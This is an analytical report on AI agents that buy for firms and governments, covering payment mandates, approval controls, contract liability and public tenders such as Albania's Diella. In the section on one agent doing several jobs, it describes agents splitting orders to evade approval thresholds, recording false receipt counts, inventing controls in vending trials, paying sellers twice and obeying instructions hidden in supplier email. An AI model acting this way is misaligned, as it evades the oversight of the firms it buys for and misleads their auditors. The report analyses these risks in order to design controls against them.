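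How close the forecast is to coming true depends almost entirely on what "intermediates" means. If AI intermediates a purchase whenever it helps find a product, software buying is already near the forecast level, because 82% of the buyers G2 surveyed had got software recommendations from a chatbot in the previous two years. If the agent has to commit the money, the 11% who would be comfortable with that are a better guide, and 90% by 2028 looks very unlikely. Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, as Jain notes. Both predictions could come true, but so many cancellations would suggest that adoption is difficult.

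Consultants writing in the trade magazine CPOstrategy in 2026 believe that autonomous agents will eventually handle as much as 90% of third-party spending (what a firm pays outside suppliers), but they give no date. They also report that 20–30% of spending at leading companies already goes through "autonomous tenders". They don't say whether either figure includes tenders that an agent runs but a person awards. They say pilots have proved that AI can match or beat human buyers on savings, but they name no pilot.

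Handling 90% of spending would be much harder for agents than handling 90% of purchases. The tail of small purchases typically makes up only about 20% of spending, so agents would also have to handle seven eighths of the spending with major suppliers, including many of the contracts that firms now give to their most experienced negotiators.

Not everyone who sells these tools expects that. Bill Fitzgerald, a vice president at the compliance software company Vanta, told Shao that agents will make more of the small, high-volume purchases on their own, but that a person will always be involved in deals worth $1 million or more. He and the consultants could both be right if "handling" a $2 million contract means that an agent collects and compares the bids and drafts the terms, and a person then decides whether to sign.

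## Spending limits, approvals and access to sellers

Settings in buying software control which orders wait for a person's approval, whereas a manager can say in a survey that she trusts AI agents without changing how her firm buys anything. The settings that vendors offer show which decisions they expect customers to keep for people, but not which settings customers choose.

### Buying a sign-in service on AWS Marketplace

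AWS Marketplace is an online shop where Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, sells other companies' software. In November 2026 it added agents that can complete a purchase. Shao reports that a company can give an agent a budget for certain products and set rules for which purchases go to a person. People still set the budget, but for each kind of product they can now either approve every order or let the agent buy alone within limits.

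Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president in charge of the marketplace, gives the example of an agent building a company's website. The login page needs a sign-in service, which many companies rent from a vendor such as Okta. In the past, the agent might have had to wait for someone to approve the purchase. Yanchyshyn thinks nobody should have to approve it, because the product manager who asked for the website may not know which service to choose. The agent could pick one, start a free trial, perhaps pay for a month, and build a working prototype.

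Approval probably adds little at the trial stage, because a manager who can't compare sign-in services would approve whatever the agent proposed. But a cheap trial can lead to a choice that is expensive to reverse. If the trial month costs $100, and rewriting the website for another service would take a developer five days at $800 a day, the agent's choice would cost $4,000 to undo. Pay-as-you-go bills also grow with use. At 2 cents per user per month, 100 testers cost $2 and 500,000 customers cost $10,000, so the firm needs a cap on the monthly bill as well as on the price at sign-up.

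The IT team still has to review the service's security even if the agent has permission to buy it, and the team has a growing list of things to check because nearly every vendor now uses AI. AWS is working with Drata and Vanta to let buyers review vendors' security records inside the marketplace. A prototype with invented accounts puts no customer at risk, so the firm could let the agent buy and test the service, but require a person to approve it before real customers enter their passwords.

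Yanchyshyn argues more broadly that, because AI tools change from week to week, companies that are comfortable with it should let agents buy some categories of product "100% independently". Bill Fitzgerald of Vanta thinks deals worth $1 million or more will always involve a person. The two views are compatible, but neither covers purchases between a month of a sign-in service and a contract of that size. The break-even rule for reviews would bring in a person much earlier, at a likely loss of $1,250 in the example used to explain it. AWS also has a commercial reason to dislike approvals, because they delay sales on its marketplace, and Yanchyshyn leaves the buyer responsible for setting the guardrails.

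### Permission that a seller can check

An outside seller can't tell from a budget in the firm's own software that an agent may spend the money. Online payment systems are designed for a person pressing "buy". Google proposed an alternative, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, more than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. The first version covered card-type payments with the user present, and the current one also covers purchases made when the user is absent.

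AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers the goods and a payment mandate covers the money. Either kind can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, authorising one final order.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, divides the work among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and places the order. A credential provider supplies the means of payment. The merchant sells the goods, and its payment processor collects the money. The "trusted surface" is the screen on which the user reads and signs a mandate. An AI model may handle the communication for any role except the trusted surface. Deterministic code must perform every mandate check, so a persuasive message can't get a $12,000 order approved when the limit is $10,000.

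### One payment from authorisation to receipt

Suppose the firm uses AP2 to buy its 40 chairs while the budget holder is on holiday.

1. Before she leaves, the agent repeats back what it thinks she wants: 40 adjustable chairs from one of three sellers, for at most $10,000. She confirms this, for example with a fingerprint, and signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them, and both should expire as soon as is practical.
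2. The agent agrees a price of $230 a chair. The seller signs a checkout for $9,200, and the agent signs closed mandates for it. These contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the quantity or price.
3. The credential provider compares the payment with the budget holder's limits and releases a payment credential.
4. The seller checks the order against its own checkout and her conditions. Its payment processor checks that the credential is meant for this order, and then takes the payment.
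5. The seller returns a checkout receipt and the processor returns a payment receipt.

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a merchant can also force the user to come back and confirm if it is unsure whether it can meet the request. If the budget holder had asked for "something like the chairs on the third floor", the order might have to wait until she returned.

| Record | Who issues it | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
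|---|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | Budget holder | She let this agent buy within these limits | That the limits cover everything she cares about |
| Checkout | Seller | The seller offered these chairs at this price | That the price is good |
| Closed mandates | Agent | The agent chose this exact order | That it chose well or that nobody tricked it |
| Checkout receipt | Seller | The seller accepted the order | That 40 sound chairs arrived |
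| Payment receipt | Payment processor | The processor accepted the payment | That the firm owed the money |

AP2's designers intend these records as supporting evidence for the payment networks' own liability rules. The protocol doesn't specify who pays for a mistake, and disputes are handled outside it.

A signature is also weaker evidence when the buyer is a firm, because the budget holder is not spending her own money as a consumer would be. It proves that she signed for $10,000, but not that her employer allows her to spend that much. The firm would have to build that check into the system that lets her sign.

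The buyer's conditions can cover only what software can test, because AP2 requires every type of constraint to come with a method for evaluating it. Software can easily check a maximum price, but it can check that chairs fit under the existing desks only if someone measures the desks and the seller publishes the height of the armrests. An agent can meet every condition in a mandate and still buy something the buyer doesn't need, so the agent that bought a man the snowboard he already owned could have had a valid mandate for it.

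Reuse is another weak point. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another until it has received a rejection. The rule is meant to stop an agent from approving several orders on one authorisation, but it works only if the agent obeys. If the agent ordered 40 chairs from each of two sellers, each order would be within the $10,000 limit, and neither seller would see the other's. The credential provider is best placed to catch the second order, if it keeps a running total.

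AP2 does let a firm keep its budget from the seller, which matters in bargaining. The budget can go in the payment mandate, which the agent shows to the credential provider and the payment companies. The seller gets the checkout mandate, so it needn't learn that the firm would have paid $250. A seller that processes its own payments may see the budget, but by then it has already signed the price of $230 and could use the information only on the next order.

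### Card networks and payments per request

Mastercard has developed a related system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. Both companies have contributed their protocols to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure sign-in. The alliance's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, explains that AP2 defines how the parties communicate what the user has authorised, while Verifiable Intent turns that authorisation into evidence that a bank, card network or merchant can check for itself. Verifiable Intent ties the user to a cryptographic key, often on the user's own device, and shows each party only the details it needs.

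A seller can't tell from a valid mandate whose software it is dealing with. According to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a vendor's guide, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol fills this gap by adding a signed statement of identity to the agent's web requests. A seller could then recognise an agent while it is still browsing.

Card payments suit a $9,200 order better than a payment of a fraction of a cent. For very small amounts, an agent can use x402, the protocol for paying per web request. The seller's server responds to a request with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment. AP2 can work with x402 when the payment is in stablecoins, digital currencies whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. An agent that makes 5,000 requests at $0.002 each spends $10, so it isn't sensible for a person to approve each payment, and the firm has to rely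 on a total limit.

Mistaken payments are harder to undo with x402 than with a card. A card network can reverse a disputed charge, but a stablecoin payment is normally final unless the seller returns the money. Signatures don't prevent a bad charge when the agent itself agrees to it, as the weaker models in *Agent Money Benchmark* often did when sellers asked them to pay twice.

### What happens when one agent does several jobs

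Firms used three controls on spending long before AI agents existed. They required approval for orders above a set amount, assigned ordering, receiving and payment to different people, and kept records that an auditor could check. All three controls become weaker if one agent does several of these jobs.

An approval threshold works only if the agent can't divide the order. If purchases above $5,000 need approval, an agent can buy 40 chairs as two orders of 20 for $4,600 each, and no person sees either. Employees do this too, but they usually know they are evading a rule. An agent told to get the chairs quickly might split the order simply because small orders go through faster. The firm can prevent this by also limiting monthly spending with each seller or on each project.

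AWS Marketplace already has controls that separate roles. A company can block any subscription that lacks a valid purchase order, which ties spending to a budget. It can also run a private marketplace, a list of the products its staff may buy. Users can request additions, but only an administrator can make them, and AWS tells the purchasing team to add a step to authorise the administrator's changes. The purchase order check is useless if the agent requesting the software can also write purchase orders, and so is the private marketplace if the agent can edit the list.

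Separating receipt from payment matters just as much. Suppose the chair seller delivers 30 chairs and invoices for 40. A warehouse worker would count 30, and the three-way match would stop the payment. An agent that handles all three steps might copy "40" from the seller's delivery note into the receipt. The order, receipt and invoice would then agree, and the firm would pay $2,300 for ten chairs it never got.

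Splitting the work between two agents helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 100 orders wrong and catches 80 of them when it checks its own work. An independent reviewer that also catches 80% of errors would let four of the remaining 20 through. A copy of the agent that misses the same errors would let all 20 through. Anthropic's office shop had this problem when its AI supervisor ran on the same model as the shopkeeper. A dishonest employee also has to persuade a colleague to join in, whereas two agents that read the same supplier email can both follow an instruction hidden in it.

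AP2 has a similar weakness, because it allows one company to play several or all of the roles. The company that supplies the agent could also supply the screen on which the budget holder approves its purchases. It would have the duties of each role it played, but more of the evidence in a dispute would come from a single party. The budget holder's signature would remain independent evidence only if she controlled the signing key.

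Audit records have the same problem. AWS describes a portal through which software can compare offers and subscribe to products, and which also produces spending summaries and compliance audits. This is convenient for a human administrator, but an agent running the whole portal would be reporting on its own purchases. That is risky, given that agents in Andon Labs' vending trials invented controls.

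Firms can keep ordering, receiving and paying separate without having a person at every step. An agent could place the order, a warehouse worker could count the goods that arrive, and fixed-rule software could pay if the count matches the order. The agent would have no access to the payment account, and the only human work would be the count, which someone probably does already.

### Walmart's conditions for shopping agents

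The seller also decides whether an agent can buy. On 21 October 2026, Walmart announced Agent Profiles, an Agent Gateway and new terms for AI agents in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that the profiles, planned for November, let customers either set a spending cap for the agent ($50, $100 or $200) or confirm each order themselves. Either way, the agent never sees their card details.

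These limits are meant for households, and even the highest is too low for an agent to buy one of the $230 chairs. But Walmart offers customers the same choice that AWS offers companies, between a spending limit and approval of each purchase, and here the seller's system enforces whichever one the customer picks. That gives the customer some protection if the agent doesn't follow its instructions.

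The home improvement chain Home Depot admits agents that identify both themselves and the customer they act for. It is in talks with Meta about how Meta's assistant, Muse, should do this. PYMNTS also reports that 80% of merchants in one of its surveys expect to pay a fee or commission on sales through agents. A commission paid to the agent's provider would create the same conflict of interest as sponsored products.

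### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon has tried to keep many outside agents out of its shop. Its best-known dispute is with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet had presented itself as Google's Chrome browser, although Amazon's conditions require agents to identify themselves. Amazon had blocked Comet in August, and it accused Perplexity of releasing a new version within 24 hours to evade the block.

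Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity had declined to use a "user-agent string", a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the assistant out of Amazon's shop while the case continued.

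The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the ruling depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions that the user's computer carries out on Amazon's website. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, with Perplexity's help. The assistant itself couldn't have done so because it is, in the opinion's words, "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

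Firms that want to send purchasing agents to websites can't rely much on this ruling. The court noted that it might rule differently on an agent with more autonomy, or on one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. An agent that compares chairs overnight from a vendor's data centre fits those descriptions better than a browser assistant on an employee's laptop. The court also left open claims based on contract, and said Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

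Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The injunction has been lifted, but the lawsuit continues and the contract question is still undecided.

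Amazon had started blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords and payment details but can't see them. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

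Amazon probably also opposes shopping agents partly because they threaten its advertising revenue. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* puts that revenue at about $68.6 billion in 2025, and agents can bypass the ads and sponsored listings that produce it. In the mock shop experiments, a "Sponsored" label even made agents slightly less likely to buy. Amazon also told the court that Comet's assistant might not find customers the best price or product, but the judges considered its evidence of this harm weak and abstract.

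Amazon lets agents buy business software on AWS Marketplace, where it runs the system they use. Elsewhere, a seller can still block an agent whose firm has given it a budget, a signed mandate and permission to act alone. If Amazon sells a chair for $220 but blocks the agent, and the lowest price the agent finds elsewhere is $230, it will report $230 as the best price. The manager won't know that a cheaper one existed unless the agent also lists the sellers it couldn't reach.

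## Legal responsibility and public purchasing

When a seller accepts an AI agent's order, whoever uses the agent is responsible for paying, even if the order was a mistake. The law treats the AI as a tool, not as a legal agent, which is a person or company with authority to act for someone else. A purchasing employee is a legal agent, and her employer can sue her if she takes a bribe from a supplier. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it can't own money, owe a duty or be a party to a lawsuit. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* points out that a court can hold a buyer to a deal without deciding whether a machine has intentions.

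### US rules on contracts that nobody reviewed

The main US text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote as a model statute for the states. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, 49 states and the District of Columbia have adopted it. New York has its own law, and a federal statute called E-SIGN covers similar ground.

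UETA defines an "electronic agent" broadly, as a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does. AI purchasing agents seem to fit this definition, although the act was written with simple software in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that sends a supplier an order within pre-programmed limits. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* enacts this rule in the same words.

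According to the drafters' commentary, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. Proskauer sees a weakness in this, because one party may program an AI agent and another may use it. A developer could program the agent to favour a partner's shop while the firm using it wants the cheapest chair. Proskauer doubts that this alone would shift responsibility to the developer, but a larger conflict of interest might.

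UETA applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, and it leaves most questions to ordinary contract law. It does include three rules for errors in the messages they exchange:

1. If the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it, that party can cancel the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too.
2. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with the other side's software can undo it if the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the mistake promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it.
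3. In all other cases, the contract and the general law of mistake decide.

The second rule covers only errors made by people. Under the commentary, an error by software counts as a system error, so only the other two rules apply. A firm can therefore lose a legal protection by handing its ordering to an AI agent. An employee who types an extra zero on a badly designed website may be able to undo the order, but if her AI agent adds the zero, the firm can't use the same rule. The loss is probably small in practice, because a website can remove the employee's right too by adding a confirmation page.

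### The UN model law

The UN's commission on international trade law, UNCITRAL (2025), wrote its Model Law on Automated Contracting with newer AI systems in mind. It adopted the model law in July 2024 and published it the following year with a guide for lawmakers. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 determines who is treated as having taken an automated system's action. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. To identify that person, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

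When a firm rents a purchasing agent and sets its limits, all three factors point to the firm. When a marketplace lends an agent to its visitors, the factors could point to different parties, because the marketplace controls the settings but the visitor gets the goods. The model law doesn't cover the relationship between an agent's user and its supplier, so a firm that has to pay for a bad order can still make a claim against the agent's supplier.

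Article 8 limits the user's responsibility. The other party can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. The parties can agree on a different rule. Countries can leave the article out because some negotiators thought such a provision was unnecessary and might interfere with national contract law.

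### An order for 1,000 lamps instead of 100

Suppose a firm tells its agent to buy 100 desk lamps at $40 each, and the agent orders 1,000. The bill is $40,000 instead of $4,000. The seller's software accepts the order, and the seller ships the lamps.

The firm is bound by default under both sets of rules, because neither requires a person to have seen the order. Whether it can get out of the contract depends on how the mistake happened and what the seller had reason to know.

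| What happened | US rules | UN model law, with Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the request, and 1,000 looked normal to the seller | The firm is probably bound | The firm is bound |
| The agent misread the request, and the seller knew this customer always bought 100 | The firm can probably cancel, unless it carried the risk of the mistake | The seller can't rely on the order if the firm could not reasonably have expected the error |
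| The seller skipped an agreed check that would have caught the error | The firm can cancel if it did its own part | The result depends on the agreement and on what each side should have known |
| An employee typed 1,000 herself and had no chance to correct it | She can cancel if she acts promptly and returns the lamps unused | Article 8 doesn't apply, because it excludes people's input errors |

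Whether the seller should have noticed the mistake therefore matters a great deal. Under the general US law of mistake, a buyer can usually get out of a contract because of its own mistake only if the mistake was basic and costly, the buyer didn't carry the risk of it, and the seller had reason to know. A court can also cancel a contract that would be unconscionable to enforce, but a business that ordered too many lamps would find that hard to show.

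If an agent orders 1,000 lamps instead of 100, a firm that has bought 100 every spring for five years has a good argument that the seller should have noticed the mistake. The argument is weak for a hotel chain placing its first order, since 1,000 lamps is a plausible quantity for such a buyer. A limit that exists only in the buyer's own software doesn't help, because the seller can't see it. If the agent had shown the seller a signed mandate for at most 100 lamps, the seller would find it much harder to deny that it should have noticed.

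Under Article 8, it also matters what the buyer could reasonably have expected. If the agent had already confused single lamps with boxes of ten in March, the firm could reasonably have expected the same mistake in April and might have to pay even if the seller noticed it. The firm also can't protect itself by never testing the agent, because it is held to what it could reasonably have expected, even if it didn't actually expect the mistake.

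It is harder to decide what a seller "should have known" when the seller also uses software. UNCITRAL considered a general rule for determining a party's state of mind when a machine acts for it, but decided to leave this to judges. Singapore's highest court faced the question in 2020, in *Quoine v B2C2*, after a currency exchange's software failed and a trader's program sold digital currency at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the trader's programmer knew when he wrote the program, found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, and refused to treat the trades as void. His program followed fixed rules, but nobody specifies in advance how a language model will respond to an order for 1,000 lamps, so the court's method is difficult to apply to one.

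If the order stands, the firm can still ask the seller to take back the 900 extra lamps. A 15% return fee would be $5,400, much less than the $36,000 the lamps cost. The firm could then try to recover the money from the agent's provider, but Proskauer reports that providers of early AI devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what their products did and asked users to cover claims against the providers. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* adds that providers manage the risk with error-prevention features and logs of what the agent did. In this dispute, the log would help show whether the agent misread the request or the request itself was wrong.

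### What courts haven't decided

There seems to be no reported US decision yet on whether a firm can cancel a purchase its AI agent got wrong. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) raised the question of whether a deal binds the user when an agent exceeds its authority, and FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* still treats it as open. An employee who makes a purchase without authority still binds her employer if the employer gave the seller reason to believe she had it. Courts could apply similar reasoning to AI agents, or they could decide that an agent is a tool, which cannot hold authority, and make its user responsible for everything it does.

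UETA's drafters expected some of this difficulty. In 1999 they wrote that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They said courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly, but didn't suggest who should pay.

The best-known recent ruling on AI agents, the August 2026 decision in Amazon's case against Perplexity, was about access to Amazon's computers, not about who pays for a mistaken order. Vaughn therefore goes too far in writing, in *The 9th Circuit’s Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum*, that the decision made users liable for what their agents do.

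Lawmakers have mostly moved towards holding users and developers responsible. A California law in force since January 2026 stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Similarly, under Article 10 of UNCITRAL's model law, a party can't excuse breaking a rule merely by pointing out that a machine did it. The model law may also spread through the Commonwealth, which has drafted a digital trade law to help its members adopt this and UNCITRAL's other newer texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

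Private buyers and their regular suppliers can agree, without waiting for the courts, that any order more than twice the usual size needs confirmation from a named person. Both UETA and the model law give effect to such agreements, and a confirmation email costs far less than a lawsuit.

### Why public buyers need a named official

A private firm can let software commit its money if its owners are willing to accept the losses, but a government spends taxpayers' money under rules that require people to make more of the decisions.

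In the US federal government, only a contracting officer can normally enter into, change or end a contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, defines this officer as a person. Each officer has a written appointment that states any limits on their authority, and agencies choose officers partly for their experience, training and judgement. Agencies can also let other employees make purchases below the micro-purchase threshold. An AI agent could find sellers, compare offers and draft a contract, but the officer would still have to enter into it on the government's behalf.

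The rules on authority also change the result of the lamp dispute. The Supreme Court held in 1947 that anyone who makes a deal with the government takes the risk that the person on the other side lacked the authority to make it. If an agency's AI agent ordered $40,000 of lamps without a contracting officer's approval, the seller might not be able to hold the government to the order unless an authorised official later ratified it. The government could argue that no contract existed, whereas a private buyer would have to show that the seller should have noticed the mistake. Sellers therefore have a good reason to ask for an official's name before shipping.

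A second set of federal rules reserves "inherently governmental" functions for public employees. In purchasing, these functions include deciding what the government will buy, voting on the board that selects a supplier, and awarding the contract. The rules are meant to keep private contractors from making these decisions, so they don't clearly cover software that an agency runs itself. The rules on contracting officers are therefore the stronger obstacle to a fully autonomous buyer.

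Public purchasing rules still leave room for automation. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts for the US armed forces, has long used fixed-rule software to evaluate quotes and award some small orders. Officials decide in advance which purchases qualify and how the software compares the quotes. This is the third degree of handover, applied to small, standard purchases.

### Reasons for the losing bidders

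Losing bidders for private contracts can usually do little more than complain, but those for federal contracts can file a protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which normally has 100 days to decide. GAO checks whether the agency's evaluation was reasonable, followed the announced criteria and is supported by the agency's records, rather than choosing the supplier again itself.

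An official who adopts a language model's ranking of bids has to be able to explain it from the bids themselves. This requirement is hard to meet because the ranking may change with the order in which the model receives the bids.

European Union law has similar protections. For larger contracts, a losing bidder can ask why it lost, and the public buyer must answer within 15 days. The buyer must usually also wait at least ten days after announcing its decision before signing the contract, so that the loser can challenge the award before it becomes hard to undo.

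EU law nevertheless lets software determine a winner in one situation. In an electronic auction, officials first evaluate the bids in full, and software then ranks them again by a formula published beforehand as bidders improve their offers. Bidders can check the result with a calculator, which they couldn't do with a language model's evaluation. Public buyers can't use these auctions for work such as designing a building, because a formula can't rank the bids.

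Italy's 2023 procurement code includes rules for automated decisions. Public buyers may automate parts of a purchase, but bidders must be able to learn that the software exists and understand its logic. A person must also be able to check, confirm or reject the software's decision, and the buyer must guard against discrimination. The code makes a particular public body answer for the result, but it doesn't prevent an official from approving whatever the software proposes.

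### Albania's AI minister

Albania made a far more ambitious promise in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. He said decisions on public tenders would gradually move from ministries to Diella, making the tenders free of corruption. If this had happened as announced, software would have chosen the winners of government contracts of any size.

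Pérez (2026) explains in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* that Diella began as a chatbot from the National Agency for Information Society, built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The government later raised it to the rank of minister. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so legal responsibility stayed with a person.

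More than a year later, the government was still describing the use of AI in tenders as a plan. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said it would begin that autumn, according to the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (October 2026). An undated government announcement, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives her target as the autumn of "next year", which may mean 2027. It also describes an agreement under which a UN agency will spend six months helping Albania's central purchasing body improve its procedures and move closer to international standards.

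The clearest recent evidence of Diella's work comes from the launch of a new model for centralised purchasing on 17 November 2026, which Diella introduced in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The headline of Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) describes Diella as helping businesses. Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, reports that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella. None of these sources describes Diella as awarding a contract. They suggest a help desk for companies that want to sell to the state, which is the first degree of handover at most.

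Public bodies still award the contracts. *Albania Cancels $45 Million Hemodialysis Tender After Sole Bidder Was Declared Winner* (Albanian Daily News, 2026) describes one example. In August 2026, a publicly owned health operator invited bids to provide kidney dialysis in five cities for four years. The only bidder was declared the winner on 10 September, but the tender was cancelled within about two weeks because of "significant errors or shortcomings" in its documents.

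Even an honest AI judge could have done little for this tender, because there was only one bid to consider and the errors were in documents that people had written before it arrived. Corruption can enter a purchase at the same early stage. An official who wants a friend's company to win can write requirements that only that company meets, and software that applies them correctly will select that company.

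The agency that developed Diella is itself under investigation for alleged tender rigging, according to a report from the news agency EFE, published as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere* relays an account of the case by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. In *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, Sula (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement.

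The allegations concern people at the agency and don't show that Diella manipulated anything. But they undermine the argument that replacing officials with software removes corruption. Whoever controls Diella's instructions and data could influence every tender, while a corrupt official in one ministry can influence only the tenders there.

The opposition also argued that Diella's appointment was unconstitutional. Albania's constitution allows anyone who could be elected to parliament to become a minister, and software can't stand for election. The decree avoids part of this problem by giving responsibility to Rama. Under the decree, Diella's title gives it no power to sign contracts, and voters and courts can still hold a person responsible.

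### Brazil's tender checks

Software has a smaller role in Brazil, where federal auditors have used a system called ALICE since the 2010s. It reads new tender documents each day and alerts auditors to signs of trouble, such as requirements that unfairly restrict competition. An auditor then decides whether to investigate. Public bodies have corrected, suspended or cancelled tenders after these checks, which is much cheaper than trying to recover money after a contract has started.

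These results don't show how many bad tenders ALICE misses or how much of the auditors' time goes on false alarms. Its mistakes are less harmful than those of a system that picks winners. An auditor who follows up a false alarm spends an hour reading a sound document, and a missed tender leaves the public no worse off than it was without the software, provided that auditors keep checking tenders themselves. This kind of check could have helped with Albania's dialysis tender, because it examines the documents before anyone bids.

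### Who sets public budgets

Even an AI agent with full authority to award contracts would not decide how much a government spends. The US constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under appropriations made by law, so Congress sets the totals and purposes. Federal officials who commit more money than Congress has provided break the Antideficiency Act and can face discipline or, if they did so knowingly and wilfully, prosecution. Albania's parliament also votes on the state budget each year.

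An agency can divide money within an appropriation, and software could advise it on how. Suppose Congress gives an agency $10 million for office equipment. An AI agent could recommend moving $50,000 from chairs to lamps, but the agency couldn't use the money to hire staff, even if the AI agent recommended it. Moving money between purposes often requires notice to Congress or a new law.

Software can influence the total budget. Officials already use forecasts to prepare their budget requests, and legislators who don't have time to check a forecast may accept its number. Legislators still vote on the budget and remain responsible for the taxes or borrowing that pay for it.
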